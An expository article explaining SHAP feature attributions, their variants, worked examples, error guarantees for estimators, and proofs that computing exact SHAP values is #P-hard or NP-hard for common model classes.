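# Why exact SHAP values are hard to compute, and what error guarantees their approximations can have

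## SHAP values, the cost of computing them, and two kinds of error

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It divides the prediction among the model's input features, giving each feature a number that is positive if the feature's value raised the output and negative if it lowered it. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, for instance, the SHAP values show how much the applicant's income and existing debts each moved the score. The rule for dividing the prediction comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share a group's winnings among its members, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee named the machine-learning version in 2017.

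Computing SHAP values directly from their definition requires the model's expected output for every subset of the features. For many common models, no one knows a fast exact method, so most reported SHAP values are estimates.

### The average over all orders

Start from knowing none of a model's $n$ features. Reveal their values one at a time, in some order, and note how much the expected output changes at each step. The change on revealing feature $i$ is that feature's contribution in that order, and its SHAP value is the average contribution over all $n!$ orders. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, define it this way:

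$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(B_\pi(i)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(B_\pi(i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the orders, and $B_\pi(i)$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The subset $S$ is called a coalition, a term from game theory.

Many orders produce the same term, because the contribution of $i$ depends on which features came earlier and not on their sequence. If the features in $S$ come first, they can do so in $|S|!$ sequences, and the features after $i$ can follow in $(n-|S|-1)!$ sequences. Collecting equal terms gives the weighted-subset form, with $N$ for the set of all features:

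$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big]$$

*Verified SHAP* (2026) writes the same weight as $1/n$ divided by the number of coalitions of that size that leave out $i$. So the average is over coalitions drawn by picking a size from 0 to $n-1$ with equal probability, then picking a coalition of that size at random. The weights are very uneven. With 30 features, the empty coalition has a thirtieth of the total weight, while each coalition of 15 features has about 4 parts in 10 billion.

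### Filling in the missing features

A model needs a value for every feature, including those outside the coalition. Game theory does not specify how to supply those values. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that this is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based methods. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input to explain, $X$ a random input from the data distribution, and $\bar S$ the features outside the coalition $S$. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) describe the common variants in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*.

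Conditional SHAP averages the model over those inputs in the distribution that agree with $x$ on the coalition:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

If a high income usually goes with a large flat, then knowing the income changes the likely size of the flat.

Interventional SHAP cuts that link. It draws the missing features from the distribution without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

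Baseline SHAP takes the missing values from one fixed reference input $z$, such as a vector of zeros, so $v(S)=f(x_S,z_{\bar S})$ involves no averaging.

When all features are independent, meaning the data distribution is a product distribution, conditional and interventional SHAP coincide. Real features are seldom independent, and practitioners have been unclear about which variant they report. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Lundberg and Lee formulated SHAP with the conditional expectation but in practice used the interventional one as an approximation. According to Marzouk and colleagues, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, two of the most popular SHAP algorithms, typically compute interventional values. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional value function the most common.

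*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the interventional SHAP value over a background dataset is the average of the baseline SHAP values obtained by taking each row of the dataset as the reference.

Whichever variant one picks, the values add up. In any single order the contributions form a chain in which each step starts where the previous one ended, so their sum is the value with everything known minus the value with nothing known. Averaging over orders leaves that sum unchanged. For conditional and interventional SHAP this gives

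$$\sum_{i}\phi_i=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

the prediction minus the average prediction. Game theorists call the property efficiency. For baseline SHAP the sum is $f(x)-f(z)$.

### An example with three features

An example classifier has three features, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. It outputs $(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3$, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. We want to explain its output on the input $(1,1,1)$, which is 1.

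With nothing known, five of the eight possible inputs lead to a yes, so $v(\text{none})=5/8$. Once $x_1=1$ is known, the output is 1 unless $x_2$ and $x_3$ both turn out to be 0, which happens one time in four. Hence $v(1)=3/4$, and by symmetry $v(2)=3/4$. Knowing $x_3=1$ settles the output, and so does knowing $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, so every other coalition has the value 1. The contributions in the six orders are these:

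| Order of revealing | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/24 |

Each row adds up to 3/8, and so do the averages, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average prediction of 5/8. The weighted-subset form gives the same numbers with less work. For feature 1 the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single other feature and 1/3 for the pair, so

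$$\phi_1=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac18+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac16\cdot 0+\tfrac13\cdot 0=\tfrac1{12}.$$

Since the coins are independent, these are both the conditional and the interventional SHAP values. Baseline SHAP with the reference $(0,0,0)$ instead gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which sum to 1. Averaging the baseline SHAP values over all eight possible references gives the interventional values. For feature 1, only two references give nonzero values, $(0,0,0)$ with 1/6 and $(0,1,0)$ with 1/2, so the average over all eight is again 1/12.

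Now suppose the second feature is a copy of the first, while the third still has its own coin. With the same classifier and input, the average prediction rises to 3/4, which leaves 1/4 to divide among the features. Conditional SHAP gives each feature 1/12, because learning any one of them settles the output. Interventional SHAP gives them 1/24, 1/24 and 1/6, partly because it runs the classifier on inputs where $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, which never occur in this population. Both answers are correct, but the interventional one describes only how the classifier's formula responds to changed inputs, while the conditional one also reflects the statistical dependence between the features.

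### How the work grows

Computing one feature's SHAP value means comparing every coalition that lacks the feature with the same coalition after the feature is added, which uses all $2^n$ coalition values. The same coalition values are enough to compute every other feature's SHAP value. Three features have 8 coalitions. The table shows how long the computation takes with more features, assuming a very fast machine that handles a billion coalitions per second.

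| Features | Orders | Coalitions | Time for all coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 | about a microsecond |
| 30 | about $2.7\times10^{32}$ | 1,073,741,824 | about a second |
| 60 | about $8.3\times10^{81}$ | about $1.15\times10^{18}$ | about 37 years |

These times are realistic only for baseline SHAP, where each coalition takes a single run of the model. The other variants need an average for each coalition. Interventional SHAP usually uses a background dataset in place of the distribution, and a dataset of 100 rows multiplies the number of runs by 100, to about 107 billion for 30 features. If the features are binary and the average covers every possible input, a coalition $S$ can be completed in $2^{n-|S|}$ ways. Computing the average for each coalition separately then takes $3^n$ terms in total, which is 27 in the example above and about 206 trillion for 30 features.

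Conditional SHAP also requires knowing or estimating the conditional distributions. Estimating them is hard because twenty binary features can take over a million combinations of values, and a dataset of a few thousand rows contains only a small fraction of them.

A long formula does not by itself make a problem hard, though. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes two functions of an $n\times n$ matrix that illustrate this. The determinant is a sum of $n!$ products, some added and some subtracted. The permanent adds them all. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds the determinant in roughly $n^3$ steps. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in November 2026 Anthropic ruled out one kind by proving that any circuit that computes the permanent using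 only additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of $n$.

SHAP values can be easy or hard to compute, depending on the model. For a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, so there is no need to go through coalitions. Showing that other models have no such shortcut requires an argument from complexity theory.

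### Polynomial time, counting and coin tosses

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. At $n=60$, $n^3$ is 216,000, far fewer than the $10^{18}$ coalitions in the table. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough test of whether a problem is feasible to solve, and write P for the class of yes/no problems that have polynomial-time algorithms.

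NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this classifier ever output yes?" is in NP because any input the classifier accepts proves that the answer is yes. For the three-feature classifier, $(0,0,1)$ is such an input. coNP is the class of yes/no problems in which every no answer has such a proof. "Does this classifier always output yes?" is in coNP, and the input $(0,0,0)$ proves that the answer for the three-feature classifier is no.

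The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains counting problems, such as counting the inputs on which the classifier outputs yes. Logicians call this problem model counting, where "model" means an accepted input, not a machine learning model. In the example, the count is 5. An exact count answers both of the yes/no questions above, because we only have to check whether it is zero and whether it equals $2^n$. Counting is therefore at least as hard as answering either question.

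Counting accepted inputs can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, a DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, so an input is accepted if it satisfies any one of the ANDs. To count all accepted inputs, we have to avoid counting an input twice when it satisfies more than one AND, as $(1,1,1)$ does in the example. Nobody knows how to do this exactly in polynomial time for formulas with hundreds of overlapping ANDs.

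Theorists use reductions to compare how hard problems are. In the version that Van den Broeck and colleagues use, a reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm for A that may call an imaginary instant solver for B. If such a reduction exists, any fast method for B would yield a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if everything in NP reduces to it, and #P-hard if everything in #P does.

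To prove that SHAP values are hard to compute, one takes a counting problem believed to be hard and shows that it could be solved using SHAP values. Van den Broeck and colleagues did this for several common kinds of model, as did Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*. Although a SHAP value is a number, classes of yes/no problems are also relevant because one can ask whether the value exceeds a given threshold.

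Hardness in this sense depends on the unproven belief that the hard problems in these classes have no polynomial-time algorithms. Whether P equals NP remains open, and Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

Faster counting algorithms appeared in the autumn of 2026, but they don't make #P-hard SHAP computations practical. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) counts the accepted inputs of a 3-SAT formula, which is an AND of many ORs with at most three variables each, in a time whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables $n$. OpenAI found an algorithm of the same kind. Together they refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 on which theorists had built hundreds of results. However, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues,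 2026) gives the running time as $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, which is only slightly below exponential and far above polynomial. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this design gain nothing on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

Most estimators, the procedures that approximate SHAP values from a limited number of model runs, use random draws. A proof that no good estimator exists therefore has to cover randomized algorithms, for which theorists use two classes of problems, RP and BPP. Arenas and colleagues define RP as the yes/no problems with a polynomial-time randomized algorithm that accepts with probability at least 3/4 when the right answer is yes, and never accepts when it is no. For problems in BPP, the algorithm may err in either case, with probability at most 1/4.

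Running the algorithm repeatedly reduces the 1/4 error probability. The probability that ten runs of an RP algorithm all miss a yes is below one in a million. For a BPP algorithm, taking a majority vote reduces the error to about 16 percent with three runs and further with more. Every problem in P is in RP, and every problem in RP is in BPP. Most theorists believe that neither RP nor BPP contains all of NP, which would mean that randomized algorithms of these kinds can't efficiently solve the hardest problems in NP.

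### Absolute and relative error

Let $\phi$ be the exact SHAP value of a feature and $\hat\phi$ an estimate. An absolute error guarantee fixes a distance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\phi-\phi|\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

A relative error guarantee scales the permitted distance to the size of the exact value:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\phi-\phi|\le\varepsilon\,|\phi|\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

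The probability is over the estimator's random draws, with the model, the input and the value function held fixed. With $\delta=0.05$, up to one run in twenty may exceed the error bound by any amount. If this guarantee applies to each feature separately, an explanation with 30 features may contain up to 1.5 such errors on average. Setting $\delta$ to 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, for each feature keeps all 30 estimates within the bound with probability at least 95 percent.

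In the three-feature example, suppose that an estimator returns 0.100 for feature 1, whose exact value is 1/12, and 0.225 for feature 3, whose exact value is 5/24. Both estimates are too high by 1/60, or about 0.017, so both meet an absolute tolerance of 0.02. The relative error is 20 percent for feature 1 and 8 percent for feature 3, so only feature 3 meets a relative tolerance of 10 percent. When values are large, an estimate can meet the relative tolerance but fail an absolute one. If a model of house prices attributes exactly 40,000 dollars to the garden and the estimate is 41,000, the relative error is only 2.5 percent, but the absolute error of 1,000 dollars exceeds a tolerance of 500 dollars.

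The two guarantees differ more as the exact value shrinks. Suppose a classifier has 30 features, each a fair coin flip, and outputs 1 if any feature is 1 and 0 otherwise. For the input where every feature is 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is $1-2^{-30}$, so the SHAP values sum to $2^{-30}$ and each is about $3\times10^{-11}$. An estimator that answers 0 for every feature, without running the classifier, is accurate to ten decimal places but has a relative error of 100 percent.

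When the exact SHAP value is zero, a relative guarantee allows no error, because any percentage of zero is zero. An estimator with such a guarantee would therefore decide, up to its failure probability, whether a feature's SHAP value is zero. With a tolerance below 100 percent, it would also get the sign right. Yes/no questions like these can be NP-hard. An absolute guarantee is not enough to answer either question for values smaller than $\varepsilon$ in magnitude.

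For a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, no SHAP value exceeds 1 in absolute value, so a relative guarantee implies an absolute one with the same $\varepsilon$. Converting an absolute guarantee into a relative one requires a lower bound on the exact value. If $\phi$ is known to be at least 0.01, an absolute error of 0.001 is a relative error of at most 10 percent. In the 30-feature case, the same 10 percent would require an absolute error of about $3\times10^{-12}$, and each added feature reduces the allowed error by more than half. Theorists' benchmark for relative error is the fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS), a randomized algorithm that achieves any requested relative error in time polynomial in the input size and $1/\varepsilon$, however small the exact value is.

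How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An absolute guarantee can be enough to find the features that moved a prediction most. In the three-feature example, the exact values of features 3 and 1 differ by 1/8, so estimates with errors below 1/16 put them in the right order. But certifying that a protected attribute such as sex had no influence on a score requires distinguishing a tiny value from zero, and an absolute guarantee does not ensure that.

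Both guarantees also measure error relative to the exact value under one chosen value function. In the population where the second feature copies the first, an estimate of 1/24 for feature 1 equals the interventional SHAP value but is half the conditional SHAP value, and more sampling can't remove that difference.

In practice, SHAP estimates often come with no guarantee of either kind. KernelSHAP works on large models, but Marzouk and colleagues point out that its explanations lack formal guarantees.

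## Proofs that exact SHAP values are hard to compute

Long before SHAP, game theorists proved that Shapley values can be hard to compute. In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) studied weighted majority games, in which each player has a whole-number weight and a coalition is worth 1 if its members hold more than half of the total weight and 0 otherwise.

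The proof starts from the problem of counting how many subsets of a list of whole numbers add up to exactly half the list's total. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, half the total is 5, and two subsets reach it, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. The proof turns the list into a game by making each number the weight of a player and adding one more player with weight 1. In the example, the total weight is now 11, so a majority needs 6. The extra player changes the outcome only by joining a coalition with a weight of exactly 5. Each of the two such coalitions adds $2!\,2!/5!=1/30$ to the extra player's Shapley value, which is therefore 2/30. Multiplying by 30 gives the number of subsets, 2. The proof uses lists in which all the solutions have the same size, so a single multiplication is always enough. Since the counting problem is #P-hard, so is computing the Shapley value.

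This game is also a case of baseline SHAP. Suppose a classifier has binary features and outputs 1 when their weighted sum exceeds half the total weight. If we explain the all-ones input using an all-zeros reference, the coalition values are those of the majority game. Computing exact baseline SHAP values is therefore #P-hard even for a classifier that only compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

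Shapley values are easy to compute in some other games. In one of Deng and Papadimitriou's examples, the players are cities and a coalition earns the income from the highways between its members. A city's Shapley value is then half the income from the highways that connect to it. Deng and Papadimitriou also point out that the difficulty of the computation depends on how the input represents the game. If the input lists all $2^n$ coalition values, even the full Shapley formula takes little time relative to the input's length. For SHAP, the input is a model and a description of the data distribution. These are usually far shorter than $2^n$, and "polynomial time" means polynomial in their length.

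### Counting accepted inputs with SHAP values

Conditional and interventional SHAP values involve averages over inputs, which connects them to model counting. Arenas and colleagues made the connection with a short identity. Let $M$ be a yes/no classifier with $n$ binary features, and let all $2^n$ inputs be equally likely. The average prediction is then the number of accepted inputs, written $\#\mathrm{SAT}(M)$, divided by $2^n$. Because the SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction,

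$$\sum_i\phi_i=M(x)-\frac{\#\mathrm{SAT}(M)}{2^n},$$

and rearranging gives

$$\#\mathrm{SAT}(M)=2^n\Big(M(x)-\sum_i\phi_i\Big).$$

For the classifier $(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ OR } x_3$ and the input $(1,1,1)$, the SHAP values sum to 3/8. The identity gives $8\times(1-3/8)=5$, which is the number of inputs the classifier accepts. Any other input gives the same count. For example, the classifier rejects $(0,0,0)$, where the SHAP values −1/12, −1/12 and −11/24 sum to −5/8, and the identity gives $8\times(0+5/8)=5$.

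So anyone with a fast algorithm for exact SHAP values could also count accepted inputs fast, by picking any input, running the classifier on it once, computing its $n$ SHAP values and putting the results into the identity. This works for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, so every hardness result for model counting on such classifiers carries over to SHAP. Model counting is #P-hard for DNF formulas and for Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Computing exact SHAP values is therefore #P-hard for both, even when every feature is an independent fair coin flip.

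*Additive Models Explained* (2025) extends the result to models that look much simpler. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of separate small networks, each of which reads a single feature. A feature's SHAP value is its network's output minus that network's average output. But the average can be hard to compute, because one number with many digits can encode many yes/no variables. The paper proves that computing exact SHAP values for these models is #P-complete, meaning #P-hard and no harder than the problems in #P, by building a counting problem into a network with one input and one output.

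The identity multiplies any error in the sum of the SHAP values by $2^n$. Rounding to the nearest whole number therefore gives the correct count only if the error in the sum is less than $2^{-(n+1)}$, which is about $5\times10^{-10}$ for 30 features.

### Computing SHAP values from expected outputs

Conversely, Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that if the features are independent, computing a model's SHAP values reduces to computing its expected output. This direction is less obvious because a SHAP value depends on exponentially many coalitions.

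We number the feature to explain 0 and the others 1 to $n$, so the model $F$ has $n+1$ features. All features are binary, and we can assume the input to explain is all ones, because we can always relabel the values. Feature $j$ equals 1 with probability $p_j$. $F_1$ is the model with feature 0 fixed at 1, and $F_0$ is the model with it fixed at 0.

Suppose we know the features in a coalition $S$ but not feature 0. The expected output is then $p_0\,\mathbb{E}[F_1\mid x_S=1]+(1-p_0)\,\mathbb{E}[F_0\mid x_S=1]$. Learning that feature 0 is 1 changes it to $\mathbb{E}[F_1\mid x_S=1]$, so the contribution of feature 0 is $1-p_0$ times the difference between the two expectations. All coalitions of the same size have the same weight in the Shapley formula. We can therefore add them up size by size:

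$$\phi_0=(1-p_0)\sum_{k=0}^{n}\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}\big[v_k(F_1)-v_k(F_0)\big],\qquad v_k(G)=\sum_{|S|=k}\mathbb{E}[G\mid x_S=1].$$

Only $2(n+1)$ numbers remain to be found, but each is a long sum. With $n=30$, the sum $v_{15}$ alone has more than 155 million terms.

The way around these sums is to change the probabilities of the features. Pick a number $z>0$ and toss a biased coin for each feature. With probability $z/(1+z)$, set the feature to 1. Otherwise, draw it from its original distribution. Each feature is now 1 with probability $(p_j+z)/(1+z)$, and the features are still independent, so the result is just another product distribution. The features that the coins set to 1 form a random coalition, which is equal to $S$ with probability $z^{|S|}/(1+z)^n$. Let $\mathbb{E}_z[G]$ be the expected output of $G$ under the new probabilities. It averages $\mathbb{E}[G\mid x_S=1]$ over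 these random coalitions, and grouping them by size gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}v_k(G)\,z^k=(1+z)^n\,\mathbb{E}_z[G].$$

The left side is a polynomial in $z$ whose coefficients are the sums we want. The right side requires only one expected output for each $z$. Computing the right side for $n+1$ different values of $z$ gives $n+1$ linear equations in the $n+1$ unknown coefficients. Only one polynomial of degree at most $n$ passes through $n+1$ given points, so the equations have exactly one solution, which Gaussian elimination finds in roughly $n^3$ steps.

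We can do this by hand for the three-feature classifier. To explain feature 1 on the input $(1,1,1)$, we fix feature 1 at 1, which leaves $x_2 \text{ OR } x_3$, and then at 0, which leaves $x_3$. Two other features remain, so three values of $z$ are enough.

| $z$ | Probability of a 1 | Expected output of $x_2 \text{ OR } x_3$ | Times $(1+z)^2$ | Expected output of $x_3$ | Times $(1+z)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
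| 1 | 3/4 | 15/16 | 15/4 | 3/4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 35/36 | 35/4 | 5/6 | 15/2 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 63/64 | 63/4 | 7/8 | 14 |

Solving $v_0+v_1z+v_2z^2=15/4,\ 35/4,\ 63/4$ gives the coefficients 3/4, 2 and 1. The corresponding equations for $x_3$ give 1/2, 3/2 and 1. The differences are 1/4, 1/2 and 0. With the Shapley weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 and the factor $1-p_0=1/2$, the SHAP value is

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot 0\Big)=\tfrac1{12},$$

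the same as the average over the six orders.

For a model with 30 features, the method needs 60 expected outputs per feature, or 1,800 for the whole explanation, instead of more than a billion coalition values. Features with more than two possible values add little difficulty, because all that matters is whether such a feature has the same value as in the explained input. Van den Broeck and colleagues therefore merge its other values into one and show that expected outputs of the original model are still enough to compute the SHAP values.

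The converse holds because SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the expected output, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the expected output. For independent features, then, a polynomial-time algorithm for exact SHAP values exists if and only if one exists for the expected output under every product distribution. The difficulty in this setting comes from computing the expected output, not from the number of coalitions. Exact SHAP values are therefore feasible for models whose expected output is easy to compute, such as linear regression and decision trees.

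*The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026) uses this equivalence to prove that SHAP values are hard to compute for certain ranking functions. Shapley values in general have no such equivalence, so the paper uses two specially built games to prove the same for ordinary Shapley values.

For baseline SHAP, the argument for the converse fails because the values sum to $f(x)-f(z)$, which takes only two runs of the model to compute and doesn't involve a count. *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* (2023) uses a different method to prove a two-way connection for yes/no functions when the explained input is all ones and the reference is all zeros. It replaces variables with ORs of several new variables. An OR of $\ell$ variables is true in $2^\ell-1$ ways and false in one way, so replacing every variable turns an accepted input with $k$ ones into $(2^\ell-1)^k$ accepted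 inputs. The total count is therefore a polynomial evaluated at $2^\ell-1$, and repeating the count with different values of $\ell$ again lets us solve for its coefficients. These are the numbers of accepted inputs with each number of ones, and the Shapley values can be computed from such counts. Counts can also be computed from Shapley values, as long as the replacement keeps the function in the class under study.

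### Logistic regression, neural networks and logical formulas

Logistic regression, one of the simplest and most common models in machine learning, converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that its expected output is #P-hard to compute even when the features are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Since computing SHAP values is equivalent to computing the expected output, its SHAP values are #P-hard to compute too.

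Their proof uses the same kind of counting problem as the majority game. Given whole numbers $k_1,\dots,k_n$ with an even total $2c$, count the subsets that add up to $c$. Each number becomes a feature, and the logistic regression is

$$F(x)=\sigma\Big(-\frac m2-mc+m\sum_i k_ix_i\Big),$$

where $m$ is a large constant. An input corresponds to the subset of numbers whose features are 1. If the subset adds up to more than $c$, the argument of $\sigma$ is at least $m/2$ and the output is close to 1. If it adds up to $c$ or less, the argument is at most $-m/2$ and the output is close to 0.

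Now pair each subset with its complement. In most pairs, one of the two exceeds $c$ and the other falls short, so their outputs add up to about 1. But if both add up to exactly $c$, both outputs are close to 0. Each equal split therefore lowers the expected output. With $P$ for the number of subsets that add up to $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}[F]\approx\frac{2^n-P}{2^{n+1}}.$$

For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, taking $m=12$ gives the model $\sigma(-66+12x_1+24x_2+36x_3+48x_4)$. Its expected output is 7/16 (0.4375) to several decimal places. Solving for $P$ gives $16-32\times7/16=2$, the correct number of subsets.

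In general, $m$ only has to grow in proportion to $n$ to keep the approximation errors small enough. But a pair of additional solutions changes the expected output by $2^{-n}$, so the expected output must be known to about that precision. The logistic function also has irrational values, which cannot be written out in full, so the proof shows that it is hard to compute a very precise answer rather than an exact one.

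This hardness result applies to SHAP values for a logistic regression's predicted probability. The model's log-odds, by contrast, are the weighted sum inside the logistic function. They are linear in the features, so their interventional SHAP values follow directly from the coefficients.

Exact SHAP values are also hard to compute for neural networks with sigmoid activations, because a single sigmoid neuron is already a logistic regression, and for naive Bayes classifiers, because the probabilities they compute have the form of a logistic regression. For DNF formulas, the problem remains hard even if no AND has more than two variables and no variable is negated. The three-feature classifier is such a formula, and its SHAP values are easy to compute only because it is small.

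### Features that depend on one another

When features are independent, SHAP values are easy to compute for simple enough models. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that when features depend on one another, conditional SHAP values can be hard to compute even for a very simple model. Their model returns the value of feature 0 and ignores the other features. If the features are independent and feature 0 equals 1, its SHAP value is $1-p_0$, where $p_0$ is the mean of feature 0, and every other feature's SHAP value is zero.

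They combined this model with a naive Bayes distribution, in which the other features are independent of each other once feature 0 is known. Feature 0 might record whether an email is spam, and the others whether it contains certain words. By Bayes' rule, each known word multiplies the odds of spam by a fixed factor, so the probability of spam is a logistic function of a weighted sum.

The proof again uses the partition problem. The initial odds are $e^{-m/2-mc}$, and feature $i$ multiplies the odds by $e^{mk_i}$ when it is 1. The value of each coalition without feature 0 is the output of the logistic regression from the previous proof. Adding feature 0 to a coalition raises its value to 1, so the SHAP value of feature 0 is 1 minus a weighted average of the logistic outputs over all coalitions of the other features. A coalition and its complement have the same Shapley weight, so the pairing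 argument still works. If no equal split exists, the SHAP value of feature 0 is very close to 1/2, and each pair of subsets that splits the total equally raises it by the Shapley weight of one coalition.

With $m=9$, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, which have an equal split, give a SHAP value of about 0.53. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 8 have no equal split, and the value is about 0.50. Checking whether the SHAP value exceeds a suitable threshold therefore determines whether an equal split exists. That problem is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP), so deciding whether a SHAP value exceeds a threshold is NP-hard under naive Bayes distributions. The result also applies to richer families of distributions, such as Bayesian networks, and to any class of models that can pick out one feature, including linear regression and decision trees.

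This result is surprising because the model just returns feature 0, so its expected output is the probability that feature 0 equals 1, and a single use of Bayes' rule gives the value of any coalition. The only hard part is summing over the coalitions. The polynomial in $z$ avoids that sum under a product distribution, because forcing some features to 1 doesn't change the distribution of the others. The method fails under naive Bayes, where learning one feature changes the probabilities of the others.

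Van den Broeck and colleagues proved a stronger result for the empirical distribution, which is the dataset itself with every row equally likely. Under this distribution, the value of a coalition is the model's average output over the rows that match the explained input on the coalition's features. Exact conditional SHAP values are #P-hard to compute in this setting, again even for models that return the value of one feature. This is perhaps the most surprising hardness result, because a dataset of 1,000 rows has at most 1,000 distinct inputs, however many features it has, and one pass over the rows gives any model's expected output.

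Computing SHAP values is hard here because the matching rows change with the coalition. Suppose a dataset has the rows $(1,1,1)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, and we want to explain the input $(1,1,1)$. The first two rows match if we know only feature 1, but only the first row matches if we also know feature 2. Each average divides by the number of matching rows, so computing SHAP values involves knowing how many coalitions of each size match exactly one row, exactly two rows, and so on.

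These numbers also determine how many ways there are to choose a set of rows and a set of columns so that every entry where they cross is 1. The small dataset has 36 such choices, including those with no rows or no columns. Counting them is the same as counting the accepted inputs of a logical formula with a variable for each row and each column. For every 0 in the table, the formula requires that the row's variable or the column's variable be true. Provan and Ball proved in 1983 that counting the accepted inputs of such formulas is #P-hard.

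The proof recovers these counts from SHAP values by enlarging the dataset. Adding $r$ rows of all ones makes a coalition that matched $\ell$ rows match $\ell+r$, which reduces each matching row's share of the average from $1/\ell$ to $1/(\ell+r)$. Adding constant columns separates the coalitions by size. The SHAP values for several enlarged datasets then give linear equations for the counts, much as different values of $z$ did for independent features. A small decision tree can represent any such dataset, so the theorem also covers the conditional SHAP values that TreeSHAP was meant to compute.

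Neither result applies to interventional SHAP. When the model returns feature 0, the interventional SHAP value of that feature is its value minus its mean, regardless of how the features depend on each other. Conditional SHAP accounts for statistical dependence, and these proofs show that computing it exactly can be intractable even for a trivial model.

### Worst cases and exact answers

A #P-hardness proof shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can handle every model in a class, unless the hard counting problems have such algorithms too. It does not show that any particular model is hard, and the instances in the proofs don't look much like models that people train. For example, the logistic regression reduction above matters only for numbers with many digits, because one can count the equal splits of small numbers quickly by keeping a table of all possible totals. For 30 numbers of 30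 binary digits each, the reduction gives coefficients of up to about 50 billion, and the predicted probability jumps from practically 0 to practically 1 as soon as the chosen numbers add up to more than half the total, even by 1.

Exact SHAP values can be much easier to compute when the coefficients are of ordinary size. Suppose a logistic regression has 30 independent binary features, and its coefficients lie between −5 and 5 and are rounded to two decimals. The weighted sum then has at most 15,001 possible values. One can find the probability of each value by adding one feature at a time, which takes at most about 450,000 steps, and then use these probabilities to calculate the expected output. Summing over all inputs directly would involve more than a billion terms. A full explanation needs 1,800 expected outputs, which take fewer than a billion steps in total, although the arithmetic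 needs many digits because solving the equations for the polynomial magnifies rounding errors.

Hardness results of this kind also apply only as the number of features grows without limit. A model with ten features has 1,024 coalitions, and going through all of them is feasible. For the empirical distribution, both the rows and the columns of the table have to grow, so going through every coalition is still feasible with ten features and a million rows.

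The proofs also require very precise SHAP values. In the counting identity, an error of $2^{-n}$ in the sum of the SHAP values changes the count by one. In the naive Bayes proof, a single equal split of 30 numbers into two groups of 15 raises the SHAP value by only about $2\times10^{-10}$. An estimate accurate to three decimal places would be too coarse for either proof, so these proofs don't show that such estimates are hard to compute.

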